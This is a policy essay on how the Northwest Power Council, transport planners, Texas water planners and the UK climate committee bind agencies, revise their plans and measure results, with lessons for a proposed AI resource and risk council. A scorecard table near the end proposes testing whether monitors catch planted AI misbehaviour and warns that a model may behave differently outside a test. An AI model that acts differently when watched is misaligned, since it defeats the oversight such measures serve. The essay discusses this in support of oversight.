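Federal officials enforce the rule at several points. A state may begin a project's environmental review without showing how it will pay for construction, but officials cannot sign the final environmental decision until the programme includes funding for the next phase. If a revenue source disappears, their approval of the plan stands, but they refuse to act on any update that ignores the loss. Regions with polluted air must also show that their plans conform to clean-air rules. A region that misses a deadline has a year's grace, after which only certain projects can go ahead.

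These conditions affect ordinary decisions every year, which makes them more dependable than the Northwest Council's veto. Their weakness is that an MPO may revise its plan at any time, so a powerful member can try to get a road it wants added.

Texas ties money to plans without the same budget test. The Texas Water Code generally bars the state from financing a water supply project that is inconsistent with the state water plan, although officials can waive the rule. In 2013 voters approved moving $2 billion of state reserves into a fund for cheap loans, which only projects in the plan can receive. The state designed the fund to support about $27 billion of projects over 50 years, but its 2022 plan listed projects totaling about $80 billion. A city has good reason to list every project it might ever want, because leaving one out could make it ineligible for a loan.

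An AI resource plan would need the stricter American transport rule more than most plans, because so much AI investment has only been announced. Planners could include data centres and power lines in the main plan only if someone had signed a contract or a legislature had approved the funds, and would list everything else as illustrative. Readers could then see how much of the promised investment was committed.

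### The surcharge

Unlike funding conditions, which withhold money, the surcharge in the 1980 Act raises a utility's power bill. The Council sets model conservation standards, mostly for buildings. If a state, city or utility fails to achieve comparable savings, the Council can recommend by majority vote that Bonneville charge the utilities concerned more for their power. Bonneville then decides whether to impose the surcharge, according to the section of the Act reproduced by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council.

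The surcharge is supposed to recover the extra cost of the missed savings, but it must be between 10 and 50 percent of Bonneville's rates. Suppose a utility pays Bonneville $40 million a year for power used in places that ignored the standards. If the missed savings cost the power system $1 million a year, the utility would still pay a surcharge of at least $4 million. If they cost $30 million, it would pay no more than $20 million. The high minimum makes the threat serious, but it may also make officials reluctant to impose the surcharge over a small failure.

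The Bonneville Power Administration has never imposed the surcharge, though it came close. The Council's 1983 plan asked states and cities to adopt its standards for electrically heated homes, which were 40 percent better than the region's toughest building code. The Council recommended a 10 percent surcharge where they had not done so by January 1986. Bonneville's *Environmental Assessment on BPA's Proposal to Apply the Council-Recommended Conservation Surcharge* shows that the agency was deciding whether to apply it.

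Grist and colleagues credit the threat of a surcharge with spurring Bonneville and the utilities to offer conservation programmes until building codes caught up. Tacoma adopted the standards, and cities and counties in Washington and Idaho followed. In 1986 Washington's legislature passed a code that achieved about half the savings the Council wanted, and from 1987 Oregon's revised code achieved about 40 percent of them. Both states came close to the full standard in 1991 and 1992, but Idaho and Montana did not until 2009. Bonneville was also paying for early adoption and marketing efficient homes, so this progress cannot all be attributed to the surcharge threat.

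The Council now wants to use the same tool on data centres. Under a standard in its draft Ninth Plan, new data centres larger than 300 kilowatts should use no more than 1.2 times as much electricity in total as their servers use. A data centre with 100 megawatts of servers could draw up to 120 megawatts in total, compared with 124 under a voluntary industry standard. Owners would also have to report their energy and water use.

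For now the Council recommends no surcharge and relies on states, cities and utilities to apply the standard. The utility would pay any surcharge, and its other customers might end up covering part of it. A surcharge would not affect a data centre whose utility buys no power from Bonneville.

### Explanations and examples

The Climate Change Act requires ministers to respond to the UK's Climate Change Committee, which cannot withhold money or charge anyone with an offence. The committee reports to Parliament on progress by the end of June each year, and the government must respond by 15 October. If ministers set a carbon budget (a five-year limit on emissions) at a different level from the one the committee recommended, they must publish their reasons.

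Ministers can meet this duty and still reject the advice. In 2023 the committee recommended that no airport expand until the country had a way to manage airport capacity as a whole. In January 2025 the government backed a third runway at Heathrow anyway. The Act binds ministers more strongly through a separate duty to have policies that will meet the carbon budgets. The High Court found the government's climate plans unlawful in 2022 and 2024, partly because ministers had approved them without enough information about whether the policies would work.

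A duty to respond suits AI risks better than AI resources. If a council reported that models had crossed a threshold for hacking skills, a regulator might have to respond within 60 days with its planned action or its reasons for not acting. If an attack followed, those reasons would be on record.

The Northwest Council has had some of its widest influence where it has no legal authority. The Act bars it from limiting the powers of states and utilities, so it cannot tell a private utility what to build. But state regulators adopted rules requiring utilities to do integrated resource planning, and Council staff helped utilities write their plans. Washington State later adopted the Energy Independence Act, which requires utilities there to plan conservation in line with the Council's methods. The building codes of all four states also largely include the Council's earlier standards.

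In the 1990s the Council described the limits of this influence. Many publicly owned utilities embraced its methods, but some did not. It expected competition between power companies to weaken the state planning rules through which it had worked. It also acknowledged that no other region had an equivalent body, yet power systems elsewhere seemed to work reasonably well. Regulators elsewhere adopted similar planning rules without a regional council, so some of the change in the Northwest would probably have happened anyway.

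### Who could be AI's Bonneville

Bonneville was a good agency to bind to the plan because it was already the region's main wholesaler of power, and it still owns about 70 percent of the region's high-voltage lines. No federal agency has a comparable position in AI, but the US government has several weaker means of influence.

| Lever | What it reaches | What it misses | Best link to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
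| Public research computing | Computing that the government buys for researchers | Almost all commercial AI | Consistency requirement |
| Government purchasing | Developers that want federal contracts | Developers without them, and models anyone can download | Consistency requirement |
| Leases on federal land | Data centres on those sites | Data centres on private land | Consistency requirement |
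| Grid connection rules | Large data centres joining the interstate grid | Most of Texas, and sites with their own power plants | Duty to consider the plan |
| State utility regulators | Rates and contracts at private utilities | Most publicly owned utilities | Duty to consider the plan |

The research computing programme works most like Bonneville, because it obtains a resource and shares it among users. Requiring the programme to act consistently with the plan would be simple, but it would affect too little of the country's computing to make much difference nationally.

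The federal government can influence the leading AI developers directly through its purchasing. Before buying access to a model, an agency could require the developer to report its electricity use or let government testers examine the model. But a developer can decline the contract, and courts have limited how far a president can extend purchasing rules without Congress. In 2021 President Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, and several federal appeals courts kept the rule on hold, partly because it had little to do with what the government was buying. Congress should therefore write the conditions on AI contracts into law.

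A lease gives the government more detailed control, but it has to set the conditions before both sides sign. It can require a tenant to pay for power lines, meet the Council's efficiency standard, install batteries or secure its models against theft. New conditions will be hard to add once the tenant has built a data centre worth billions of dollars.

Grid connection rules cover far more data centres. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the interstate grid, decides cases on evidence from the parties, so a strict duty to follow another body's plan would suit it badly. Congress used a softer duty in the 1980 Act, when it told the commission, which also licenses dams, to take the Northwest Council's fish programme into account as far as practicable. A similar clause could require the commission to explain any connection rule that departed from the national AI plan. Developers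 might respond by building their own gas plants, so planners would also need to track those plants.

State regulators have the most influence over who pays for a data centre's power. Congress cannot simply order them to carry out a federal plan, but it can require them to consider one. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 already makes them hold hearings on a list of federal standards and decide whether to adopt each one. The Supreme Court narrowly upheld this arrangement in 1982, and ten years later Congress added integrated resource planning to the list. Congress could now add a standard on contracts for large data centres, such as a minimum term or a payment for leaving early. It could also offer grants for power lines to states that adopt the standard, much as it does with transport money.

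Together, these levers could make a resource plan matter. They would be weakest at sites that generate their own power on private land, and some developers may choose such sites to avoid the grid's delays and conditions.

### What would need new law

Most of the tools affect where a developer builds and what it pays, but give a planner little power over what the developer does inside the building. An AI risk plan would therefore depend on powers that Congress has not yet granted.

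The first of these is compulsory reporting. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supply, to make developers report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A reporting duty in a statute would be harder to cancel, but Congress should let the council's plan set the threshold. Judging by figures published by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, Biden's threshold would have missed most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026.

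Government testers would also need a legal right to examine a model before release. The UK's AI Security Institute has no such right, and the American testing office works mainly through agreements with companies. Without that right, a trigger in the plan would take effect only when a developer chose to share the evidence.

The most controversial power would let an agency delay a model that had crossed a threshold. Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing, so this would take an Act of Congress. The law could divide the work as the 1980 Act does, with the council publishing the threshold and a federal agency applying it. But the 1980 Act's procedure for major resources would be far too slow to copy. Its two fixed waiting periods alone total 150 days, and a developer could use its model internally throughout. The agency would need the power to order a short pause and hold the hearing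 during it.

Developers would challenge such an order in court. They could argue that the threshold was arbitrary, that the tests were unreliable or that rules on publishing a model's code restrict free speech. A published plan would help the agency defend itself, because it would show that officials had set the threshold before they knew which company would cross it.

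## Keeping the plan current when the technology moves fast

Officials who set a threshold before they know which company will cross it may find it out of date by the time one does, as happened within three years to President Biden's reporting threshold. AI performance and costs have changed faster. AI models' scores on FrontierMath more than doubled between the end of 2025 and September 2026. Epoch AI estimated that month that costs were falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost a dollar when planners published their plan would cost less than a thousandth of a cent when they revised it five years later.

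The forecasts in a five-year AI plan may well be obsolete when it is published. But existing planning bodies change their plans between full revisions, and much of what a plan decides does not depend on the latest AI model.

### How often planning bodies revise

| Body | Full revision | What happens in between |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest Council | Review at least every 5 years; the last two plans came 6 years apart | A mid-term assessment; the draft Ninth Plan adds annual studies |
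| MPOs | Every 4 years in regions with polluted air, every 5 elsewhere | Amendments at any time |
| Texas regional water planning groups | Every 5 years | Major and minor amendments |
| Dutch Delta Programme | Review of the strategy every 6 years | A new programme each year, alongside the national budget |

The rules for amendments matter as much as the length of the cycle. When an MPO adds or drops a major project, federal rules require it to take public comment and show again that the region can pay, but small changes require neither step. Texas also has a quicker process for minor amendments, and its Water Code lets a regional group write a simplified plan every other cycle if supplies and demand have not changed much. The Dutch adjust projects and funding every year and inspect their main dikes every twelve years.

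The Northwest Power and Conservation Council has the hardest plan to amend. Before "any major revision," it must ask fish and wildlife agencies and tribes for recommendations and update its fish and wildlife programme, according to its *2021 Northwest Power Plan* (2022). The latest round, which started the Ninth Plan process, began in early 2025, and the Council expected to finish it in summer 2026. The Council therefore has a strong reason to update its advice between plans without amending the plan, but Bonneville's purchases have to be consistent with the plan, not the advice.

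### A plan that came before ChatGPT

The Council began work on its 2021 plan in February 2019 and adopted it in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its staff estimated that data centres used 657 average megawatts in 2021 and would use between 952 and 1,369 by 2041.

The Northwest Power and Conservation Council underestimated how much computing people would want, which was a bigger mistake than its assumption about efficiency. It expected demand for services from large standalone data centres to grow by about 7 percent a year, but their electricity use to grow by only 1.9 to 3.7 percent a year because the technology would become more efficient. Even with no efficiency gains, 7 percent growth would have added only about 1,500 average megawatts by 2041. In March 2024 the staff's lowest forecast was that data centres and chip factories would add 1,700 average megawatts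 by 2029.

The table compares the 2021 plan with the forecasts that followed, all in average megawatts. The later data-centre figures include chip factories.

| Forecast | Growth in data-centre load | Total regional demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 plan | 295 to 712 between 2021 and 2041 | 20,580 to 25,895 in 2041 |
| Mid-term updates, spring 2024 | 1,700 to 6,500 between 2023 and 2029 | 25,000 to 26,000 in 2029 |
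| First Ninth Plan forecast, April 2025 | About 2,200 (medium) or 4,800 (high) by 2030 | 31,000 to 44,000 in 2046 |

By 2024, staff expected the region's demand to reach the top of the 2021 plan's range twelve years early. At the growth rates in the 2025 forecast, demand in 2041 would be roughly 28,000 to 38,000 average megawatts. That forecast leaves out new energy savings, but even after subtracting the 2,400 average megawatts of savings that the 2021 plan called for, the bottom of the new range would only fall to the top of the old one.

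Data centres explain only part of the gap. The 2021 plan forecast that transport would use no more than 904 average megawatts in 2041, partly because the Council bases its forecasts on laws already in force. Oregon and Washington adopted their 2035 rule on zero-emission cars later in 2022. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Technical Appendix F* now forecasts that electric vehicles will account for an average of 7,878 megawatts of the regional peak in 2041, about twice as much as data centres. New laws could also make an AI plan's forecasts wrong.

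The Council warned in its 2021 plan that its forecasts could miss important causes of growth after the first five or six years, and it promised to report changes without waiting for the next plan. Two years after adopting the plan, it released a web page for this purpose, which a committee would review at least quarterly (Winkel, 2024, *Mid-term Assessment of the 2021 Northwest Power Plan*). In the first version, the Council advised the region to build at least as fast as the plan proposed and named industrial load growth as a risk.

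Updates needed little formality. In May 2024, Light (2024), in *Mid-Term Assessment Summary*, asked the committee for a "head nod" on changes that included the new data-centre figures. Staff had also identified developments that the planners had not expected. During a January 2024 storm, the region imported more power than the Council's model allowed, and the owners of several coal plants now planned to burn gas in them instead of closing them.

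The plan's strategy held up better than its forecasts. By May 2024 the region had built about 90 percent of the plan's minimum for renewables and was on course to meet its conservation target. Demand was still within the forecast range, so the Northwest Power and Conservation Council (2024) judged the strategy sufficient in the near term. But for 2029, according to a summary by E3 (2026), the Council's study found that supply would be adequate only if the region built to the upper end of the plan, and would fall short if conservation lagged or data centres grew faster. The strategy therefore lasted roughly the five or six years for which its writers had trusted their forecasts, although slow grid connections probably helped by delaying new load.

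The Council was much slower to put the new figures into a plan that binds Bonneville. It formally began the Ninth Plan in February 2025 and hoped to adopt it in November 2026. In July 2026 members held back the draft for a month so staff could study a single regional conservation target, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Council working toward releasing draft Ninth Power Plan for public review, comment* (2026). Adoption may now slip into early 2027, when the forecast will be almost two years old. The Council expects to develop the following plan between 2030 and 2032, so a plan based on the 2025 forecast could still bind Bonneville six or seven years after staff made the forecast.

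Utilities have similar trouble keeping up. In July 2025, the Washington Department of Revenue published draft findings that requests for new load were outpacing planning processes, and that utilities might have to buy more power on the market until they could build enough supply. The Pacific Northwest Utilities Conference Committee, whose forecasts supported the five nuclear plants, still publishes a regional forecast every year. In 2024 it projected that demand would grow by more than 30 percent in a decade, three times the growth it had projected three years earlier (Baumhardt, 2024, *Demand for electricity in Northwest projected to grow 30% in decade*). Building new supply is even slower. The draft Ninth Plan calls for 11 gigawatts of new generation in about five years, but the region took a decade to add its last 10 gigawatts (Samayoa, 2026, *Federal council recommends big push for more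 Northwest electricity generation*).

### What changes in months and what takes years

AI models and prices can change within months, but most of what a resource plan would cover takes years to build. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published in 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported that data centres in Northern Virginia were waiting up to seven years for power. A gas plant can take as little as a year to build, but turbine manufacturers had so many orders that a plant ordered then was unlikely to run before 2030. New types of reactor would not contribute much until the mid-2030s.

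Building chip factories and training skilled workers also takes years. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. An electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years.

Somebody has to make these decisions early, whether or not a planning body exists. If a power line takes seven years to build, a utility that needs it in 2033 must rely on a forecast made in 2026. Revising the plan every year would not get the line built sooner. Rapid progress in AI makes forecasts for 2033 less reliable, including the private forecasts that utilities and developers would use without a planning body.

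The critic could rightly reply that the right size for the line depends on things that change every few months, such as how much computing each task needs. A plan with a long cycle should therefore favour projects that would still be useful if its AI forecast were wrong. If a data centre closes, other customers will probably use a line into a growing city, but there may be none for a line to a remote site with one tenant.

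| Part of an AI plan | What sets the pace | Suggested cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for power lines, minimum contract lengths, what developers must report | Investments that last for decades | 5 years |
| Sites, power lines, water supply, training places | Lead times of about 4 to 10 years | 5 years, with a yearly check |
| Load forecast for the next few years | Construction and signed contracts | Yearly |
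| Public computing | Chip generations and rental prices | Yearly, with the budget |
| Risk thresholds and tests | Models' abilities | Every few months |

Fewer parts of an AI risk plan can be revised on a long cycle. Backup systems for hospitals and training for government inspectors can be, because both take years to do well. Risk thresholds go out of date much faster, so the plan should set out how officials choose a threshold and leave the number to them. For example, a reporting rule could cover the ten models with the highest scores on a set of named tests, instead of every model trained with more than a fixed number of operations. This rule would stay current as the technology advanced, but it would miss a dangerous model in eleventh place and would still cover ten models if all of them were harmless.

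### Yearly updates, triggers and permanent staff

Yearly updates are the simplest remedy, and in its draft Ninth Plan the Council promises annual studies of load growth, power markets and the adequacy of supply. But forecasts can change too often for a plan to follow each one. In March 2024 the Council's high case had data centres and chip factories adding 6,500 average megawatts by 2029. Thirteen months later, the high case was 4,800 by 2030, a drop larger than the output of the region's only nuclear reactor. If Bonneville had been required to follow each update, it might have started buying power in 2024 and tried to cancel the contracts in 2025.

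Yearly forecasts can also have no effect, as in the 1970s, when utilities lowered their forecast every year and kept building. An AI council could publish a forecast each year but change what agencies must do only when two updates in a row moved in the same direction. This would delay its response by up to a year but avoid yearly hearings on new obligations.

Triggers can start an early revision when events depart from the plan, but it is hard to choose what to measure. A trigger based on metered load would not have worked for the 2021 plan, because actual demand was still within range in May 2024. One based on the staff's forecasts would have worked that March, when their lowest forecast of growth over six years was more than double the plan's highest forecast for twenty. But forecasts depend partly on developers' announcements, so hype could also set off the trigger. Signed grid contracts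 would be a better measure, because they are firmer than announcements and still appear years before the load does. Planners can still begin a revision on weaker evidence than they would need to build a power line, since a false alarm wastes only staff time and some hearings.

A trigger in March 2024 might not have given the Northwest a new plan much sooner. The latest fish and wildlife round took about a year and a half, so a full revision would probably have finished in late 2025 at the earliest, little more than a year before the Ninth Plan. Congress could avoid this delay by letting an AI council reopen one chapter at a time, as MPOs and Texas water planners can amend individual projects. Developers would then press the council to raise the demand forecast without changing the rules on who pays. To prevent that, the law could require the council to reopen the chapter on costs whenever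 it increases planned supply.

Both remedies need staff who are already in place when conditions change, which a commission that disbands after each report would not have. The Council's forecasters spent two years between plans rebuilding their model so that several people could run it and forecasts could be more frequent. *Ninth Plan Demand Forecast* (Simmons, 2025) reports that they chose new software in March 2023, had it running by September 2024 and published results in April 2025.

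Permanent staff are expensive and have to divide their time. In 2024 the Council's planners were updating the mid-term assessment while preparing the next plan. They also did not foresee the AI boom, although some had studied the region's electricity for years. The mid-term assessment's new data-centre forecast came in March 2024, 16 months after ChatGPT's release. That delay is tolerable for a power line that takes seven years, but far too long for a threshold meant to identify a dangerous model.

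## Judging whether the plans worked

A planning body can revise its plans on time and still make little difference. To credit a plan with a result, an evaluator has to measure the result, estimate what would have happened without the plan, and rule out other causes. Estimating what would have happened is usually the hardest part. Electricity use in the Northwest hardly grew between 2010 and 2020, when utilities there were spending heavily on conservation, but it hardly grew in the United States as a whole either. The rest of the country is an imperfect comparison, because many other states had their own conservation programmes.

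The Northwest Council allows a better comparison than most. The 1980 Act requires it to secure a resource (electricity) and limit a harm (the damage dams do to fish and wildlife). The same eight members oversee both jobs, and Bonneville pays for much of the work on both, so any difference in results is probably due more to the jobs than to the planners.

### Energy savings and who counts them

The Regional Technical Forum (2026), the committee of specialists that estimates savings for the Council, reports that the region saved 8,247 average megawatts between the Act's passage and October 2026. That is about four times the average output of Grand Coulee Dam, the region's largest power plant. The Forum says the savings met more than half of the growth in demand since 1980.

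Nobody can meter saved electricity, so the Forum agrees on a standard saving per unit for common measures, and utilities multiply that figure by the number of units they installed. For a large one-off project, such as new pumps in a paper mill, engineers can compare metered use before and after.

The baseline is an assumption about how much of the saving would have happened anyway. Suppose a utility offers rebates on efficient water heaters, which use 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year, while standard ones use 3,000. If 40 percent of buyers would choose the efficient model without a rebate, the average heater on the market uses 2,600, so each rebate should count for 600 kilowatt-hours, not 1,000. If the utility gives 100 typical buyers a rebate, the total is correct, because 60 of them change their minds and save 1,000 each. But if it gives 50 rebates and 40 go to people who would have bought the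 efficient model anyway, it will claim 30,000 kilowatt-hours and save 10,000.

The Regional Technical Forum recently moved a measure it first adopted in 2009 to a market baseline of this kind. It has also warned about programmes whose effects last only a year or two. A utility that retunes the same building's controls every year could claim one average megawatt of savings six times over a six-year plan, although the grid never has more than one at a time.

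The Council's total also includes savings from building codes and appliance standards, some of which would have come into force without the Council. The Bonneville Power Administration's *Energy Conservation Annual Review* puts the share that Bonneville achieved with its customers and partners at 2,534 average megawatts since 1982. The Forum works in public, which helps, but it counts the savings of the organisations that fund it, which are Bonneville, the Energy Trust of Oregon and utilities, according to Northwest Power and Conservation Council staff.

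Economists have tried to check such claims against electricity sales. In 2004 David Loughran and Jonathan Kulick estimated that American utilities' programmes in the 1990s had cut sales by 0.3 to 0.4 percent, whereas the utilities claimed about 2 percent. In 2008 Maximilian Auffhammer and colleagues reworked the data, giving larger utilities more weight, and found that the utilities' claims could be right. A randomised trial provides firmer evidence, but only for one programme. Meredith Fowlie and colleagues encouraged a random selection of more than 30,000 Michigan households to apply for free insulation and furnace work. Engineers' models had predicted more than three times the savings that appeared on the bills. The programme mainly saved gas, so the result does not apply directly to the Northwest.

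Independent estimates of cost vary less. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that utilities across the country spent about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour saved between 2009 and 2015, based on the savings that utilities reported. Toshi Arimura and colleagues estimated about 5 cents from sales data for 1992 to 2006. Either figure would compare well with the cost of power from most new plants, though neither includes the part that customers paid themselves. The cheapest savings are probably gone, and in Oregon and Washington the draft Ninth Plan would accept savings that cost up to 15 cents.

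This evidence supports the Council's claim that conservation became a major resource, but it does not justify a figure as precise as 8,247. Even if half of those savings would have happened anyway, the rest would match the output of about four large nuclear reactors.

### Five million salmon

The fish and wildlife programme has an equally concrete goal, and the Council has missed it. In 1987 the Council set out to "double the runs" of salmon and steelhead (a sea-going trout) to five million adults a year, from an implied level of about 2.5 million. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Staff presentation on Fish and Wildlife Program goals and objectives* (2024) put the average for 2014 to 2023 at 2.3 million. The average had fallen to 1.3 million in the 1990s, so the runs have recovered, but only to roughly their 1987 level.

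That presentation was the first comprehensive report on the programme's results in the Council's 44 years, and many of the indicators had missing or incomplete data. The Moscow-Pullman Daily News (2024) also pointed out that a single total doesn't show whether a fish belongs to an endangered population or where it is heading. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found that spring Chinook salmon in the upper Columbia had fallen to one of their lowest levels on record, even though a hatchery opened there in 2013.

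Even the programme's cost is open to argument. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *2024 Report on Bonneville Power Administration's Fish and Wildlife Expenditures* (2025) gives a total of $1.37 billion for the 2024 fiscal year, about five times the $271 million that Bonneville spent directly on the programme. The total includes $856 million for the modelled cost of replacing electricity that the dams did not generate because of the fish. A defender of the programme can cite the lower figure and a critic the higher one, both from the same report. The Council publishes Bonneville's figures without verifying them.

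Some intermediate results are much better. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *2026 Columbia River Basin Fish and Wildlife Program* (2026) states that more than 95 percent of young fish now survive each dam, compared with 70 to 85 percent in the 1980s. A young salmon from Idaho has to pass eight dams, so its chance of surviving all of them would be about 17 percent at 80 percent survival per dam and about 66 percent at 95 percent. This leaves out deaths in the reservoirs, and the survivors still face several years at sea, so the runs remain far short of the goal even though the dams are safer.

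The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, found that 11 federal agencies had spent about $3.3 billion on salmon recovery between 1982 and 2001. GAO's *Columbia River Basin Salmon and Steelhead* (2002) reported "little conclusive evidence" of how much this spending had affected the number of returning fish. In 2018, GAO could not determine how much the federal government was spending to restore the basin.

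### Did the spending produce wild fish?

Jaeger and Scheuerell, an economist and a biologist, made the most ambitious attempt at an answer in *Return(s) on investment* (2023). They used 50 years of counts of four fish species at Bonneville Dam, the lowest dam on the Columbia, which nearly all fish heading upriver pass. From these, they estimated how the counts varied with government spending, hatchery releases, ocean conditions, river flow and the size of the parent generation. They compared each year's count with spending two to four years earlier, to match each species' life cycle.

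Returns rose with spending. In one version of the model, an extra $1 million went with about 1,500 more adult fish across the four species, or roughly $670 a fish. But most of these could have come from hatcheries. The counts do not distinguish hatchery fish from wild ones, and the spending figures include money for hatcheries. The laws on endangered species aim to restore wild fish, so the researchers needed an indirect test:

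1. Their main model attributed an average of 631,000 returning adults a year, between 2003 and 2018, to spending and hatchery releases combined.
2. They separately estimated how many hatchery fish came back, by multiplying the number released by survival rates from tagging studies. The answer was 782,000 a year.
3. If restoration had added wild fish, the combined figure should have been larger than the hatchery figure. It was 19 percent smaller.

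The combined figure was smaller in all ten versions of the model, by 5 to 51 percent. Spending accumulated over several years also had no larger effect than one year's spending, as it should have if restored streams kept producing extra fish. Jaeger and Scheuerell concluded that they could not reject the hypothesis that the spending had not benefited wild fish.

This does not show that the money was wasted. The test subtracts one uncertain estimate from another and captures only the net effect. If better habitat added 100,000 wild fish and competition from hatchery fish removed 100,000, the test would show no gain. It also covers all federal and state spending on endangered runs, and Bonneville's programmes made up 43 percent of the federal part. The test therefore evaluates the whole recovery effort, and the Council's plan was only one influence on that effort.

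Newspapers made a stronger claim. Baumhardt (2023) wrote in *Billions spent on hatcheries, habitat fails to help native Columbia River salmon* that the projects were contributing to the decline of native fish. The Washington Policy Center's *A new study on Columbia Basin salmon is interesting* (2023) objected that the researchers had not tested that claim, and quoted an email in which one of them agreed that the analysis showed only an overall effect. The think tank, which has opposed removing dams on the Snake River, added that habitat projects around Puget Sound had not increased wild salmon either, although dams are not a major factor there. That points to causes across the whole region, such as the ocean or seals.

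Others argue that fish numbers should be compared with the collapse that might have happened without the spending. In *Flatlining salmon and steelhead numbers in the Columbia Basin* (Bartoo-Smith, 2025), Jeremy FiveCrows of the Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission called it "kind of a miracle that the numbers are even flatlined." He may be right, since the region's human population has grown and its rivers have warmed. Jaeger and Scheuerell looked for an underlying decline that spending might have masked and found none, but a simple trend line could miss a temporary one.

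Jaeger himself criticized how agencies chose projects. The Act directs them to consider cost-effectiveness, but he told the Portland television station KGW that nobody had ever seriously used it to decide where to spend. Agencies went ahead with easy projects, such as planting trees along streams, and put off harder choices.

The Council adopted its 2026 programme unanimously in June (Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Council approves 2026 Columbia River Basin Fish and Wildlife Program* (2026)). The programme keeps the five-million goal but drops the 2025 deadline that Jaeger and Scheuerell cite. The Council now says that any near-term deadline "may not be feasible" and asks for "meaningful progress" by 2035, without giving a number. Many of its other targets begin with "contribute to", because agencies outside the programme share responsibility for meeting them. This wording is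 fair, but it makes it almost impossible to establish that the programme has failed.

The Council wants the dams to follow the same operating rules for long enough that scientists can judge the effect, which is difficult while courts and agencies keep changing them. The campaign group Save Our Wild Salmon has a different priority, and its *Northwest Power and Conservation Council adopts 2026 Fish & Wildlife Program* (2026) criticised the Council for leaving out August spill, the late-summer release of water past the turbines.

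### Projects built and miles driven

Planners in other sectors often report a simpler measure, the share of planned projects that were built. For its 2012 plan, the Texas Water Development Board asked the sponsors of about 500 projects in the previous plan, from 2007, about the projects' status. The sponsors reported that a little over a quarter had made some progress and about one in eight were complete.

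The rate looks poor, but the plan covered 50 years and many projects were not yet due. The rate also falls when a city postpones a reservoir because its people are using less water than forecast, even though that is a good decision. A more useful measure would compare how much water each region could supply in a repeat of the worst drought with how much it would need.

In transport, the share of projects that match the plan is even less informative, because an MPO can amend its plan to fit a project. California offers a better test. A 2008 state law made its 18 MPOs write plans to reduce car emissions per person, mainly by putting homes, jobs and public transport closer together. The state's Air Resources Board, which has to check the results, reported in 2018 that emissions per person from car travel were rising, although the MPOs' plans had projected cuts.

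Regulators had approved most of those plans based on models. The outcome also depended on city councils, which decide where developers may build, and on fuel prices and incomes, which no MPO controls. There is no comparison to show whether people would have driven even more without the plans, but the state did not get the result it had planned for.

### A scorecard for AI

An AI resource plan would resemble the Council's work on energy conservation. A planner can meter a data centre's load, count the hours of computing that researchers receive and see who paid for a power line. Results follow directly from decisions, and the agency that pays often gains. Bonneville needs less power when its customers save some, whereas protecting fish reduces the electricity it can sell.

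Reducing AI risk looks more like restoring salmon, because the result depends on developers, criminals, foreign governments and many agencies, and the companies that could prevent a harm may lose money by doing so. Progress on AI risk is harder to judge, though, because salmon return every year and can be counted. Biosecurity specialists estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent a year for one level of AI ability and 1.5 percent for another. The chance of a decade without one is 97 percent at the lower rate and 86 percent at the higher. A planner who first thought the two rates equally likely would put the chance of the lower one at only 53 percent after ten years without an epidemic.

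A risk plan therefore needs intermediate measures, some of which can be nearly as reliable as a meter reading. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple disguises to order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers of synthetic DNA, and 36 sent them. A planner could repeat the test every year.

| Goal | What to measure | What to compare it with | How it could mislead |
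|---|---|---|---|
| Enough power for AI | Megawatts requested, connected and used | The plan's forecast range | Developers may have gone elsewhere |
| Fair bills | Cost of lines for data centres that other customers paid | The terms of the original contracts | Costs may appear only when a tenant leaves |
| Public computing | Hours delivered to researchers per dollar | Commercial rental prices | Says nothing about the value of the research |
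| Safer DNA supply | Share of disguised test orders that suppliers refuse | Last year's test | Buyers may turn to foreign suppliers |
| Resilience to cyberattacks | Time a hospital needs to restore services in a surprise drill | Hospitals still waiting for funding | Real attackers may be better than the testers |
| Control of AI systems | Share of deliberately planted misbehaviour that a developer's monitors catch | The same test on earlier models | A model may behave differently outside a test |

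The dams show how the measures in the lower half of the table can mislead. Fish survival at each dam improved greatly while the runs stayed far below the goal, and DNA suppliers could likewise pass every test while the danger moved to foreign suppliers. The council should report such measures as progress on one step, and separately publish what it knows about actual epidemics, thefts and attacks.

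The council could test the effect of some measures by introducing them in stages. If Congress paid for offline backups at 400 hospitals but could equip only 100 a year, a lottery could decide the order. Drills in the second year would then compare the 100 equipped hospitals with 300 similar ones still waiting. The method costs little because most hospitals have to wait anyway, but it would not work for a rule that applies to every AI developer at once.

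Congress should define the measures of success in the law that creates the council, before anyone has results to defend. Each measure needs a numerical target and a deadline, since almost any increase in salmon by 2035 could pass as "meaningful progress". An auditor such as the GAO should collect the results every year. The Northwest shows the risks of leaving measurement to the planners, since the organisations whose savings the Forum counts also pay for it, and the Council took 44 years to report fully on fish.

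Spending on monitoring will not help if planners collect the wrong data. Research and monitoring took 36 percent of Bonneville's spending on endangered fish over two decades, according to Jaeger and Scheuerell, yet the counts at the dam still combine wild and hatchery fish. An AI council could make the same mistake with crime statistics. If police don't record whether a criminal used AI to commit a fraud, no later analysis can separate those cases from other frauds.

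## What kept these bodies alive and what ended them

Good results evidently do not determine whether a planning body survives. The Northwest Council has fallen short of its salmon goal since 1987 but still operates. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on new technologies, was praised for thorough, balanced reports, yet Congress closed it in 1995. Legislators who want an AI council to outlast the government that creates it need to know what else explains survival, and the closures are the best place to look.

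### Four closures

The article *National Resources Planning Board (NRPB)* calls the Board the only national planning agency in US history. The Board began in 1933 inside the federal public works administration. President Roosevelt reorganised it by executive order in 1934 and 1935, then moved it into his executive office in 1939. It planned public works, studied rivers and land, and encouraged states and cities to write plans. It could advise other agencies but not direct them.

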